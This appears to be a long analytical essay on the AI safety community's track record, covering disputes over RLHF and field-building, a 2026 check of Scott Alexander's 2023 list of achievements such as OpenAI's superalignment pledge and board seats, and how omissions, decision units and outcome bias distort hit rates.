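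Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. Field-building also created a movement that has long worried publicly about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now draw on its ideas to work out what to do. He thought this might outweigh the damage from speeding up AI. The grantmaker agreed, and doubted that the world would have had much more time to prepare if the community had not sped up AI. The grantmaker thought that this slower world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them.

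The symmetry argument rules out the unfair practice of tracing harms through a long chain of events while crediting only direct benefits, but it does not establish how large the harms or benefits are. A critic can count both and still conclude that three companies spending billions of dollars on AI have mattered more than the AI safety movement. Habryka himself called a strongly negative total "pretty plausible". Another commenter thought early safety work might have started the race sooner and sped it up, but added that this would be a weak argument against new safety work, since nobody can now undo the race.

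The same counterfactual standard should apply to blame and credit. If DeepMind would have found other investors within a year, the community is responsible for about a year of its progress. Concern about AI might also have grown later without the community, in which case the community deserves less credit for it. But the AI companies were probably more likely to appear without the community than the movement was, because investors had a commercial motive to fund them, while hardly anyone could make money by worrying about extinction.

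Habryka thinks a single total hides the important differences, because some field-building is predictably very good and some is predictably very bad, and the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. He said he could predict the results of whole classes of programme with fairly high confidence, though individual organisations would vary. When a reader asked which classes were good and which were bad, he offered only his rule of thumb about whether a programme leads people to jobs that reward explaining AI or to jobs that reward building it. He gave no list of predictions, so nobody can yet check whether he is right.

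### Bensinger and Alexander on the world without Anthropic

In April 2026 the argument turned to what would have happened if safety-minded people had stayed out of AI companies. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, had said there was only about a 55% chance that effective altruism had had a good effect on AI risk. Asked what it had done wrong, he named its early funding of two leading AI companies and the staff it had supplied to them. He also accused effective altruists of choosing their statements by how people would react instead of saying what they thought.

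Bensinger is usually a little sceptical that people who worsen the AI race make much difference, because others might have taken their place. But he thought ordinary scientists in the same position would have stated their fears more plainly, and that governments readily ban technologies that sound frightening. On this view, effective altruists were worse than their likely replacements.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that they had not hidden their views. Holden Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying, and Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Alexander argued that if MIRI had had its way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and no safety-minded people would have joined AI companies. xAI, Meta and OpenAI would now be racing each other, he said, with alignment teams that did little more than stop chatbots from saying bad words. No head of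 a leading company would be warning policymakers, and Jan Leike would not have large amounts of computing power for alignment research.

In exchange, the world would have gained a couple of years, which Alexander called "pointless". He argued that people begin to prepare only when AI becomes impressive enough to alarm them. Suppose that happens in 2023 and AI becomes dangerous in 2030, which leaves seven years to prepare. If both dates are delayed by two years, to 2025 and 2032, people still have seven years.

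The argument works for a delay that shifts both dates equally, but not for slower progress after people have become alarmed. If AI took twice as long to get from the alarming stage to the dangerous one, people would have 14 years to prepare instead of seven. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the converse point that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Some preparation also started before the alarm. MATS began about a year before ChatGPT, and MIRI's theoretical work much earlier, so a delay would have given both more time. The extra years would have had some value, though perhaps less than the same number of years would have today.

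Habryka objected that Alexander had left out what people would have done instead. More than 200 people worried about AI risk, he said, had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from within. They could have drafted treaties, prepared for negotiations between the US and China, and explained the danger to the public. A fair comparison has to include this work, although nobody knows how many of them would have done it or how well it would have gone. An adviser who briefs European policymakers estimated that about 88% of the ones they dealt with had never discussed the risk, which gives some idea of the need for such work.

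Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought Bensinger and Alexander had both misdescribed what other people believed. He said Bensinger had attributed the views of Anthropic's leaders to people who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, and that Alexander blamed MIRI far too much for the public's doubts about AI risk. He also questioned one of the benefits Alexander had claimed, a secret alignment project at Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Another reader said that, as far as they knew, the company had published nothing about how it would advance alignment.

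Bensinger apologised for grouping people carelessly and said the effect of effective altruism on AI risk had probably been positive. Alexander withdrew his charge that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates. They still disagreed about MIRI's part in the AI race. Alexander held it responsible for introducing DeepMind to its funders, while Bensinger called the story that MIRI had started the boom a myth and doubted that MIRI had sped up AI on balance. Even if the introduction took place, as Ben Landau-Taylor says it did, it may have made little difference to the timing of later developments.

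Alexander's view has a little independent support. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest grade in 2025, so without Anthropic the industry would probably have had weaker safety practices. But even that grade was low, and it does not measure how much competition from Anthropic pushed the other companies to move faster.

One reader separately questioned whether solving safety problems might do more harm than good. If companies hold back a model until they have solved the problems they can see, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves the hidden ones in place. A second reader replied that companies rarely delay a release over unsolved problems, so solving them does little harm. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits both accounts. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over problems its tests had revealed, which suggests that solving them would have led to a release. But it sold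 GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, even though the model had crossed a critical threshold.

### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the hardest case, because it may have made AI both safer and more profitable. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his part in developing it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to solve the basic problem of training a model on human judgments before they could study harder ones. For example, people cannot always tell whether an action is good, and a model might learn to mislead them. The remedies he proposed for these problems used the same methods. He also wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical.

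He gave three main reasons for thinking RLHF had not sped up AI much: training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable, and safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He also relied on the overhang argument, that progress held back now would come faster later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

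Habryka thought this was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also said that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own version in between, which he took as a sign that RLHF was not about to happen anyway. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF.

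Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. The two men then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%.

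| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | Time by which it brought forward artificial general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Christiano's estimate | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka's estimate | About 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he thought the new money would go more directly towards very powerful AI and might set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both figures are guesses, and even the higher one is months rather than years. They cover the whole release, of which RLHF was only one part.

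Christiano also doubted that so many causes could each have had so large an effect. If ChatGPT, better chips and Google's decisions are each credited with an enormous change in investment, those changes can add up to more than the actual change. He later conceded that the effects of independent causes do not simply add up, because some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred such causes, each raising or lowering investment by $10 billion, would typically change the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. A $10 billion effect from one cause was therefore less implausible than it had seemed.

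Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023, offered a rough test of whether imitation could substitute for RLHF. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he considered it commercially useless because it behaved so badly. If he was right, imitation was a poor substitute. But his belief about its training rested on another writer's guess, and other commenters thought Microsoft might have trained it badly or used poor data.

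One commenter on the post argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, is a real effect, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the good. He was right that these are not the only two possibilities, but the same reasoning limits his defence, because if RLHF was coming anyway, the safety benefit of having it early shrinks along with the harm.

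How large that benefit was depends on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano admitted that much of the follow-up research had not worked on the models available at the time. He had expected techniques such as debate between AI systems to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he was wrong about the model size by a factor of about 100. He thought the strongest argument against his impact was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought the better case for harm concerned safety-minded people who helped to train large language models. This is close to Richard Ngo's charge that they achieved the opposite of what they intended.

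*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) sets a stricter standard. It recommends work that improves safety relative to capabilities, preferably without improving general capabilities, and gives training on user preferences as an example of safety research that advances capabilities. RLHF fails the stronger version of this test because it made chatbots more useful for almost everything. It might pass the weaker one, but showing that would require a measure of how much safer it made chatbots, and neither Christiano nor his critics had one.

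## Eleven achievements claimed in 2023, checked against 2026

In November 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed some of effective altruists' accomplishments, eleven of them in AI, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He was replying to critics on social media who said that effective altruists had only ever endorsed Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who turned out to be a fraudster, and bungled the removal of OpenAI's chief executive. Alexander wrote that "the accomplishments are things nobody except us notices or cares about". Because his list is dated and names specific achievements, readers can check whether they have lasted, which is easier than checking whether they did any good.

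Three of the eleven achievements concern research. One is RLHF. Another combines RLAIF, in which an AI model rates outputs instead of people, with the foundations of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The third is the founding of the AI safety field. Four achievements concern companies: OpenAI's promise to fund work on superintelligence, developers' cooperation with ARC Evals, seats on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic. The other four are influence on legislation, President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and a favourable opinion poll.

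Alexander counted anything that effective altruists had funded or worked on, and said he was slightly conflating them with rationalists and other people worried about AI. This rule is lenient because it also counts work that would have happened anyway. For RLHF, his evidence was that at least two of the original paper's six authors were effective altruists, and that the first people to rate outputs were volunteers from the effective altruist and rationalist movements.

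One entry exists in two wordings. In one, AI companies "commit to the ARC Evals battery of tests". In the other, they only "work with ARC Evals". Readers quoted the weaker wording on the Effective Altruism Forum after Pablo (2023) shared the essay there. It is the accurate one, since the evaluators said they did not oversee AI companies.

### The superalignment pledge

Alexander wrote that the community had helped convince OpenAI to give 20% of "company resources" to a team working on superintelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised only "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", meaning a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of its money or staff. If the company's computing power then grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total.

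OpenAI aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It said that RLHF would not be enough because people could not reliably supervise such systems. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the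 shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The two reports may share some anonymous sources, so they corroborate each other less than they seem to.

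OpenAI's best defence is that its promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count. On this reading, it had until July 2027 to keep the promise. But Leike says that when he complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had no reason to say that if OpenAI had meant to catch up later.

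OpenAI denies that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be isolated. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing models in development, but they did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

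Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", so it may have kept safety researchers at OpenAI who would otherwise have left. The effect wore off, and by August 2024 Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Leike has continued his alignment research at Anthropic, so some of the work OpenAI had promised to support went ahead at a competitor.

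The pledge was probably already failing when Alexander listed it. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, because Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for more. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Outsiders knew only that OpenAI had made the pledge.

### The OpenAI board seats

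Alexander next claimed that the community had held two seats on OpenAI's board and had majority control "for one wild weekend". The first seat came with Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017 and later went to Helen Toner. Tasha McCauley held the second, though Alexander did not know how she got it. The seats were unusual because, according to the New Yorker passage in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, OpenAI's board had a duty to put the safety of humanity before the company's success.

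The New Yorker reported two episodes that suggest the seats brought Open Philanthropy less influence than it had hoped for. In one, Holden Karnofsky objected that OpenAI's plan to set up a company with capped profits badly undervalued the non-profit, but the plan went ahead. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, while the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

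In the other episode, Microsoft launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing, and McCauley learned of it only because an employee stopped her as she left a board meeting. It is hard for a board to prevent further breaches if it learns of them by chance.

In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a director, had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages to show that Altman should not run the company. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes The New Yorker's description of such memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". No single document proved the case, and Altman disputes parts of the account. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley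 left the board.

Alexander thought the community might still have some board seats. He noted that Larry Summers, one of the provisional board's three members, had said he believed in effective altruism, and that Adam D'Angelo, another member, seemed to have sided with effective altruists in the dispute. According to Tech Brew, by April 2026 Altman's allies filled the board, and an inquiry into the allegations against him had ended without a written report.

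Even if the community regained a seat on OpenAI's board, the new director would have less power than Toner had. In October 2025 OpenAI turned itself into a for-profit company in which the non-profit holds 26%, and all but one of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board.

It is unclear whether the seats belonged on a list of achievements. In the comments on Pablo's post, elifland was puzzled that Alexander counted them as a success and the failed dismissal as one of the movement's mistakes. The commenter also considered RLHF and Anthropic controversial entries.

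Elifland also disputed the size of the mistake. Alexander had written that he was not sure such blunders cancelled out saving even one life, let alone the 200,000 that effective altruists had saved through global health work. But 200,000 people are 0.0025% of the world's population, so to someone who fears human extinction, the dismissal would matter more than all those lives if it changed the probability of extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points. Another commenter, Ben West, replied that Alexander was arguing from premises his readers already held. That is a reasonable way to persuade sceptics, but it does not help to judge a strategy meant to reduce the risk of extinction.

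### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about a month before Alexander's list. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Alexander wrote that the community had "probably" helped, but said he had no secret knowledge. He quoted the administration's description of the order as the strongest set of actions any government had taken on AI safety.

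President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress. California's safety law has a narrower reach, but a governor could not repeal it without the legislature.

The less conspicuous American AI Safety Institute outlived the order in a weakened form. By late 2026 the administration had its own system for testing advanced models before release. The order deserves little credit for that system, because the president who revoked the order built the system after AI models had become much more dangerous in cybersecurity.

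### Public opinion

Alexander's last entry was "Won the PR war". His evidence was a poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents can agree with such a statement without giving anything up, so the result does not show how they would rank AI against health care or inflation, or whether they would vote for a candidate because of it.

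Later evidence is mixed. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* listed the American public's distrust of AI among its reasons for optimism. But people can distrust AI because they fear for their jobs, without thinking about extinction. That same month, Alexander partly blamed MIRI for the public's doubts about AI risk. If the community had won the argument in 2023, fewer doubts should have remained.

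The community's influence on voters' opinions is also uncertain, since ChatGPT had given them their own reason to think about AI. The best test would be to ask voters the same question again and ask what they would give up for more safety.

### Power or safety

Some forum readers objected that Alexander had counted the wrong things, and one complained that much of his list consisted of effective altruists ending up in positions of power. Another commenter checked all 26 entries in the essay, including those on health and animal welfare, and thought that description fitted only three: the board seats, Anthropic and the influence on legislation.

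The first commenter then recounted and put eight of the eleven AI entries in this category. The five additions were the founding of the field, the superalignment pledge, the work with ARC Evals, the executive order and the Taskforce. The commenter thought the government entries had so far produced new institutes and promises of money, and had mostly put people who cared about safety into influential jobs. The three entries left out were RLHF, the other research advances and public opinion.

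The second commenter replied that creating something is different from having power over it, and gave the example of Karl Marx, who founded communism but is dead and holds no position. The first commenter thought the comparison proved the opposite, because anyone who worried that the movement might harm the world as communism had would count many of these entries as causes for concern.

The first commenter was right about 2023, because none of the eight entries had demonstrably reduced harm by then. But influence can lead to more useful results later. The Taskforce became an institute whose tests have led companies to fix some of their safeguards, and METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has patched.

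The recount was also a fair guide to what would fail. OpenAI's pledge, the board seats and the executive order were all among the eight, and in each case the community depended on someone else's continued consent. This was true even of the board seats, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff accept the decision.

### Whether undramatic results lasted longer

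The table sorts the entries by how they looked in November 2023. "Mixed" entries had a famous moment but depended on slow work by many people.

| Entry | When listed | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Mixed | Lasted: Ngo describes its spread to DeepMind and Anthropic, though people still dispute whether it helped |
| RLAIF and interpretability | Undramatic | Interpretability lasted: OpenAI chose Goodfire to study what happens inside its models during training |
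| Founding the field | Undramatic | Lasted: *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers |
| Superalignment pledge | Dramatic | Lost: Kahn's sources say that OpenAI never delivered the computing power |
| Work with ARC Evals | Undramatic | Lasted: the team became METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic |
| OpenAI board seats | Dramatic | Lost: Altman's allies fill the board, according to Tech Brew |
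| Anthropic | Dramatic | Lasted: the Future of Life Institute gave it the best safety grade in 2025, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause |
| Influence on legislation | Undramatic, though Politico had just made it news | Lasted: the EU, California and New York have passed laws, but the community's share in them is unclear |
| Biden's executive order | Dramatic | Lost: Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
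| Frontier AI Taskforce | Mixed | Lasted: it is now the AI Security Institute, which reports a budget of £66 million a year |
| Public opinion | Undramatic | Unclear: *Have we already lost?* cites public distrust of AI, which is not the same as fear of extinction |

Three of the four dramatic entries were gone by 2026, while none of the undramatic ones had clearly failed. If three of the ten entries with a clear outcome had been lost at random, all three would have been dramatic about 3% of the time. Counting the two mixed entries, RLHF and the Taskforce, as dramatic raises that to about 17%, so the pattern depends heavily on how one classifies them.

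Even these percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. The entries were sorted after their outcomes were known, which makes it easy to favour one side in doubtful cases. There are only eleven entries, and the losses among them were connected, since the board seats disappeared in the same crisis that worsened the superalignment team's shortage.

It is also harder to notice when undramatic results fail. OpenAI's disbanding of a team and Trump's signing of a revocation both made the news. No single decision could end the AI safety field, but it could fail gradually. If a few hundred of its researchers gradually moved to work that mainly made models more powerful, the field might look as healthy as before, and it would still count as having lasted in a check like this one.

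Whether an achievement lasted may have depended on how easily others could reverse it, rather than on how dramatic it was. Those that survived include organisations with their own staff and money, such as METR, the British institute and Anthropic, which was a dramatic entry when Alexander listed it. Those lost were a promise, two board seats and an order that a new president could cancel. On this explanation, the community should prefer results that others cannot easily take back, whether or not they attract attention. It also fits the fate of Anthropic's pause pledge, which the company could drop while remaining strong itself.

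An achievement can also last without doing good. Alexander claimed that effective altruists had majority control of Anthropic because most of its trustees belonged to the movement. Anthropic's survival does not show that they kept control, or that their control ever made the company safer. Critics who think Anthropic has intensified the race to build powerful AI would count its survival as a harm.

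The list is also a defender's selection. One reader pointed out that it left out effective altruists' role in helping to start OpenAI, a role many people in AI regard as a serious mistake. It contains no quiet projects that had already failed by 2023, because it is a list of achievements. It therefore shows only that the undramatic work Alexander was proud of in 2023 mostly survived for three years, not whether undramatic work in general lasts longer.

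## How omissions change a hit rate and what a hit rate says about judgment

Scott Alexander's list leaves out failures, and critical histories leave out many of the successes that defenders care about. Omissions change a hit rate only if the author leaves out a larger share of the successes than of the failures, or the reverse. If an author leaves out half of each, the hit rate stays the same.

A short calculation gives the size of the change. Suppose an author counts a share *s* of all the successes and a share *f* of all the failures. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures, then appear to be

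apparent odds = (*s* × successes) / (*f* × failures) = true odds × (*s* / *f*)

In an invented example, a community makes 100 decisions, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail. Most of the successes are undramatic, but only half of the failures are. People who write retrospectives notice 80% of the dramatic results and 20% of the undramatic ones.

| Result | Number | Counted in retrospectives |
|---|---|---|
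| Dramatic successes | 10 | 8 |
| Undramatic successes | 40 | 8 |
| Dramatic failures | 25 | 20 |
| Undramatic failures | 25 | 5 |

The authors count 16 successes and 25 failures, so *s* is 0.32 and *f* is 0.5. The true odds are 1 and the apparent odds are 0.64, which makes a hit rate of 50% look like 39%. The authors overlook undramatic successes and undramatic failures equally often, but the bias arises because more of the successes are undramatic.

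A defender now finds the 32 missing undramatic successes and adds them. Someone else then adds the 20 missing undramatic failures.

| Record | Successes | Failures | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospectives | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| With the missing undramatic successes | 48 | 25 | 66% |
| With the missing undramatic failures too | 48 | 45 | 52% |
| All decisions | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The defender's correction makes the hit rate 16 points too high, a larger error than in the retrospectives, where it was 11 points too low. Adding successes to a list that contains failures always raises the hit rate, so such a correction would make the community look better even if its true record were terrible. Premise 4, that counting the missing results raises the hit rate, is therefore trivially true if people count only the missing successes.

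If retrospectives count failures as well, the premise depends on which kind of result is more often undramatic. If the example were reversed, with 25 of the successes and 40 of the failures undramatic, retrospectives would include 25 successes and 16 failures, a hit rate of 61%. A full count would lower that rate. No one has counted undramatic results of both kinds for the AI safety community.

The formula also shows how strong the bias would have to be to explain a poor hit rate. If a community was right half the time but a list shows three successes and seven failures, authors would have to be 2.3 times as likely to notice a failure as a success. A bias that strong is possible, but someone defending the community's record would need evidence for it.

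### Undramatic failures

The best evidence about quiet failures comes from *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), a review of what became of people and projects that received small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in November 2018 and April 2019. In the second round, the fund gave 21 grantees a total of $875,150, according to its *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The fund later paid for Marius Hobbhahn's early safety research.

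Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum at least two years after the grant. He consulted few other people and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 by how they turned out compared with what one might have expected.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
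| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40% and found it disappointing, though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table shows slightly higher figures. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and these grants received 41% of the money.

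The hit rate depends mostly on the six grants about which Sempere found very little. If all six failed, the rate is 48%, and if all six succeeded, it is 74%. He at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A search like his can therefore miss both successes and failures.

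A grant can also be rated "as successful as expected" without achieving much, if expectations were low. Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. In one, a $50,000 grant had kept a meeting place for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. He rated this as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account. In the other, Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere rated this more successful than expected, but he did not know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

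He kept the rest of the assessments private because he thought most of the grantees had taken reasonable risks and a bad review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. As a result, none of the failures he found appears by name in the public record, whereas successful grantees have no such reason to stay anonymous.

A few abandoned projects are better documented because the people who ran them wrote about them. RAISE tried to create an online course in AI safety. More than 80 people volunteered, but most did not turn up regularly, so the founder began paying people instead. He spent nearly all his time on administration and rarely had enough money for more than the next two months. After about two years, one research organisation stopped supporting RAISE and the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down, so he closed it. He later noticed that a course from Cambridge was doing well with existing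 reading material, and was baffled that he had never thought of doing that.

Another organisation, AI Safety Support, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. By then the person running it was burnt out and would not have wanted to continue even with full funding.

Research can fail just as quietly, as much of the early follow-up work on RLHF did. Researchers who drop an approach usually move on to another one without any organization shutting down.

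Arkose is harder to classify. It arranged calls with experienced machine-learning professionals to interest them in AI safety, and spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It then closed because no major funder would support it. Only 52% of the professionals gave feedback, and Arkose reported that 78% of those said the first call had accelerated their involvement. That is about 126 people, or 41% of those who took part, and they answered immediately after the call, before they could have done much.

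Funders gave Arkose little or no explanation. They may have known of some weakness, such as a risk that a clumsy call would put senior researchers off the subject. If not, they were at fault for letting a useful programme close.

### What counts as one decision

A retrospective could count Arkose as one failed organisation, as dozens of helpful conversations or as a mistake by several funders, and each choice would produce a different hit rate.

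MATS raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an author lists ten decisions, approves of three and counts MATS as one of the three. A defender could object that MATS had run ten cohorts by summer 2026 and that each was a success. Counting them separately would give 12 successes out of 19 and raise the hit rate from 30% to 63%. A critic could likewise count the OpenAI grant, the board seat and the staff who went to work there as three failures instead of one, which would lower the original rate from 30% to 25%.

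Sempere avoided this by using grants as his unit. He chose the Long-Term Future Fund partly because its grants were clearly separate, and he could not split one success into ten after seeing the results. A retrospective on the whole community has no such natural unit, so its author should at least choose one before judging the results.

Counting successes in a fair unit can still exaggerate the amount of evidence. For its tenth cohort, MATS reused a design that had already worked, so that cohort's success is only weak evidence of whether the original decision to support the programme was wise or lucky. Success in ten unrelated programmes would be much stronger evidence.

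### Why size matters more than the count

A hit rate treats a failed website and a dangerous arms race as one failure each. Take the most flattering record in the example, with 48 successes and 25 failures. Suppose every success is worth 1 and every failure costs 1, except for one failure that costs 100. The total is

48 − 24 − 100 = −76

A community with a 66% hit rate would still have done far more harm than good if one of its failures were large enough, however many good training programmes it had run. Critics such as Richard Ngo, who accuses safety researchers of speeding up AI, therefore do not need to show that the hit rate is low. Defenders can likewise point to one large success. If one of the 16 successes in the 39% record were worth 100, each other success 1 and each failure minus 1, the total would be plus 90.

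Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, built its strategy on this second possibility. In "Hits-based giving" (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained that it would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would do enough good. He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. He considered them equally promising because each prevents 500 deaths on average.

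A funder who made ten grants of the risky kind could expect to prevent as many deaths as one who made ten of the safe kind, but there would be a 35% chance that all ten risky grants failed. If they did, a retrospective would show a hit rate of zero for that funder, even though both funders had chosen equally well.

Karnofsky's evidence that such bets pay off was mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These examples don't show how many bets failed for each success. Karnofsky raised this problem in a footnote and replied that he had not searched a huge number of philanthropists for his examples, since all of them would probably have been among the most prominent in their fields.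 His reply reduces the problem but does not give a failure rate.

Later in 2016, Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to have it done. Yet in 2021 Sempere was surprised to find that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor any of its large donors had done a review like his.

The funder, Coefficient Giving, now describes a less extreme pattern in *Hits-Based Giving*. It expects some grants to have no effect, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also names bets that have not succeeded so far. Research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria has not yet saved any lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness won little of the public money it sought. None of the successes or failures described there comes from the funder's work on AI safety,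 so they do not help show whether that work has produced a hit.

Hits-based giving is a weaker defence of a low hit rate in AI safety than in global health. In Karnofsky's example, a failed grant only wastes $1 million, but a failed attempt to influence an AI company could help it build dangerous systems sooner. Successes would not make up for that kind of failure as easily. Karnofsky did recommend looking at the worst plausible case as well as the best.

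A funder can also use the policy to excuse any record, by saying that the big success is still to come. This excuse becomes less credible as failures accumulate. Suppose each of a good funder's grants has a 10% chance of a very large success, and each of a poor funder's has a 5% chance. An observer who thinks a funder is equally likely to be good or poor then sees ten of its unrelated grants fail. The probability that the funder is good falls only from 50% to about 37%. After 50 failures and no successes, it falls to about 6%.

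A hit rate is evidence about judgment when it covers a long series of separate decisions of similar size. But retrospectives on AI safety usually discuss only a handful of decisions, many of which involve the same people and companies.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people account for this when they judge others' decisions. In five experiments, they gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, along with the outcome of the decision.

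In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 if they read that the man had died, though the doctor had faced the same odds in both versions.

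Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised a decision's rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect these ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions with good outcomes more highly.

The students may have suspected that a real doctor would have known more than the description included. Baron and Hershey therefore tried gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

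Participants also judged the choice by how the rejected option would have turned out. When the man took the certain $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Someone writing a retrospective can make the same mistake by comparing a grant with an alternative that happened to do well.

The last experiment set outcomes against good reasoning. Participants read about a student who drew cards on behalf of both the student and the participant, with a red card winning each of them $20. In one version, the student began with a deck whose mix of red and black was unknown, then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck suggests that it contains plenty of reds, so a winner should stay with it and a loser should switch. Since both switched, the losing student chose better than the winning one. Yet of the participants who read about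 the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. Of those who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The bias was weaker when participants predicted a doctor's future competence. A good outcome added only about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, and participants gave the same prediction in 62% of the matched pairs.

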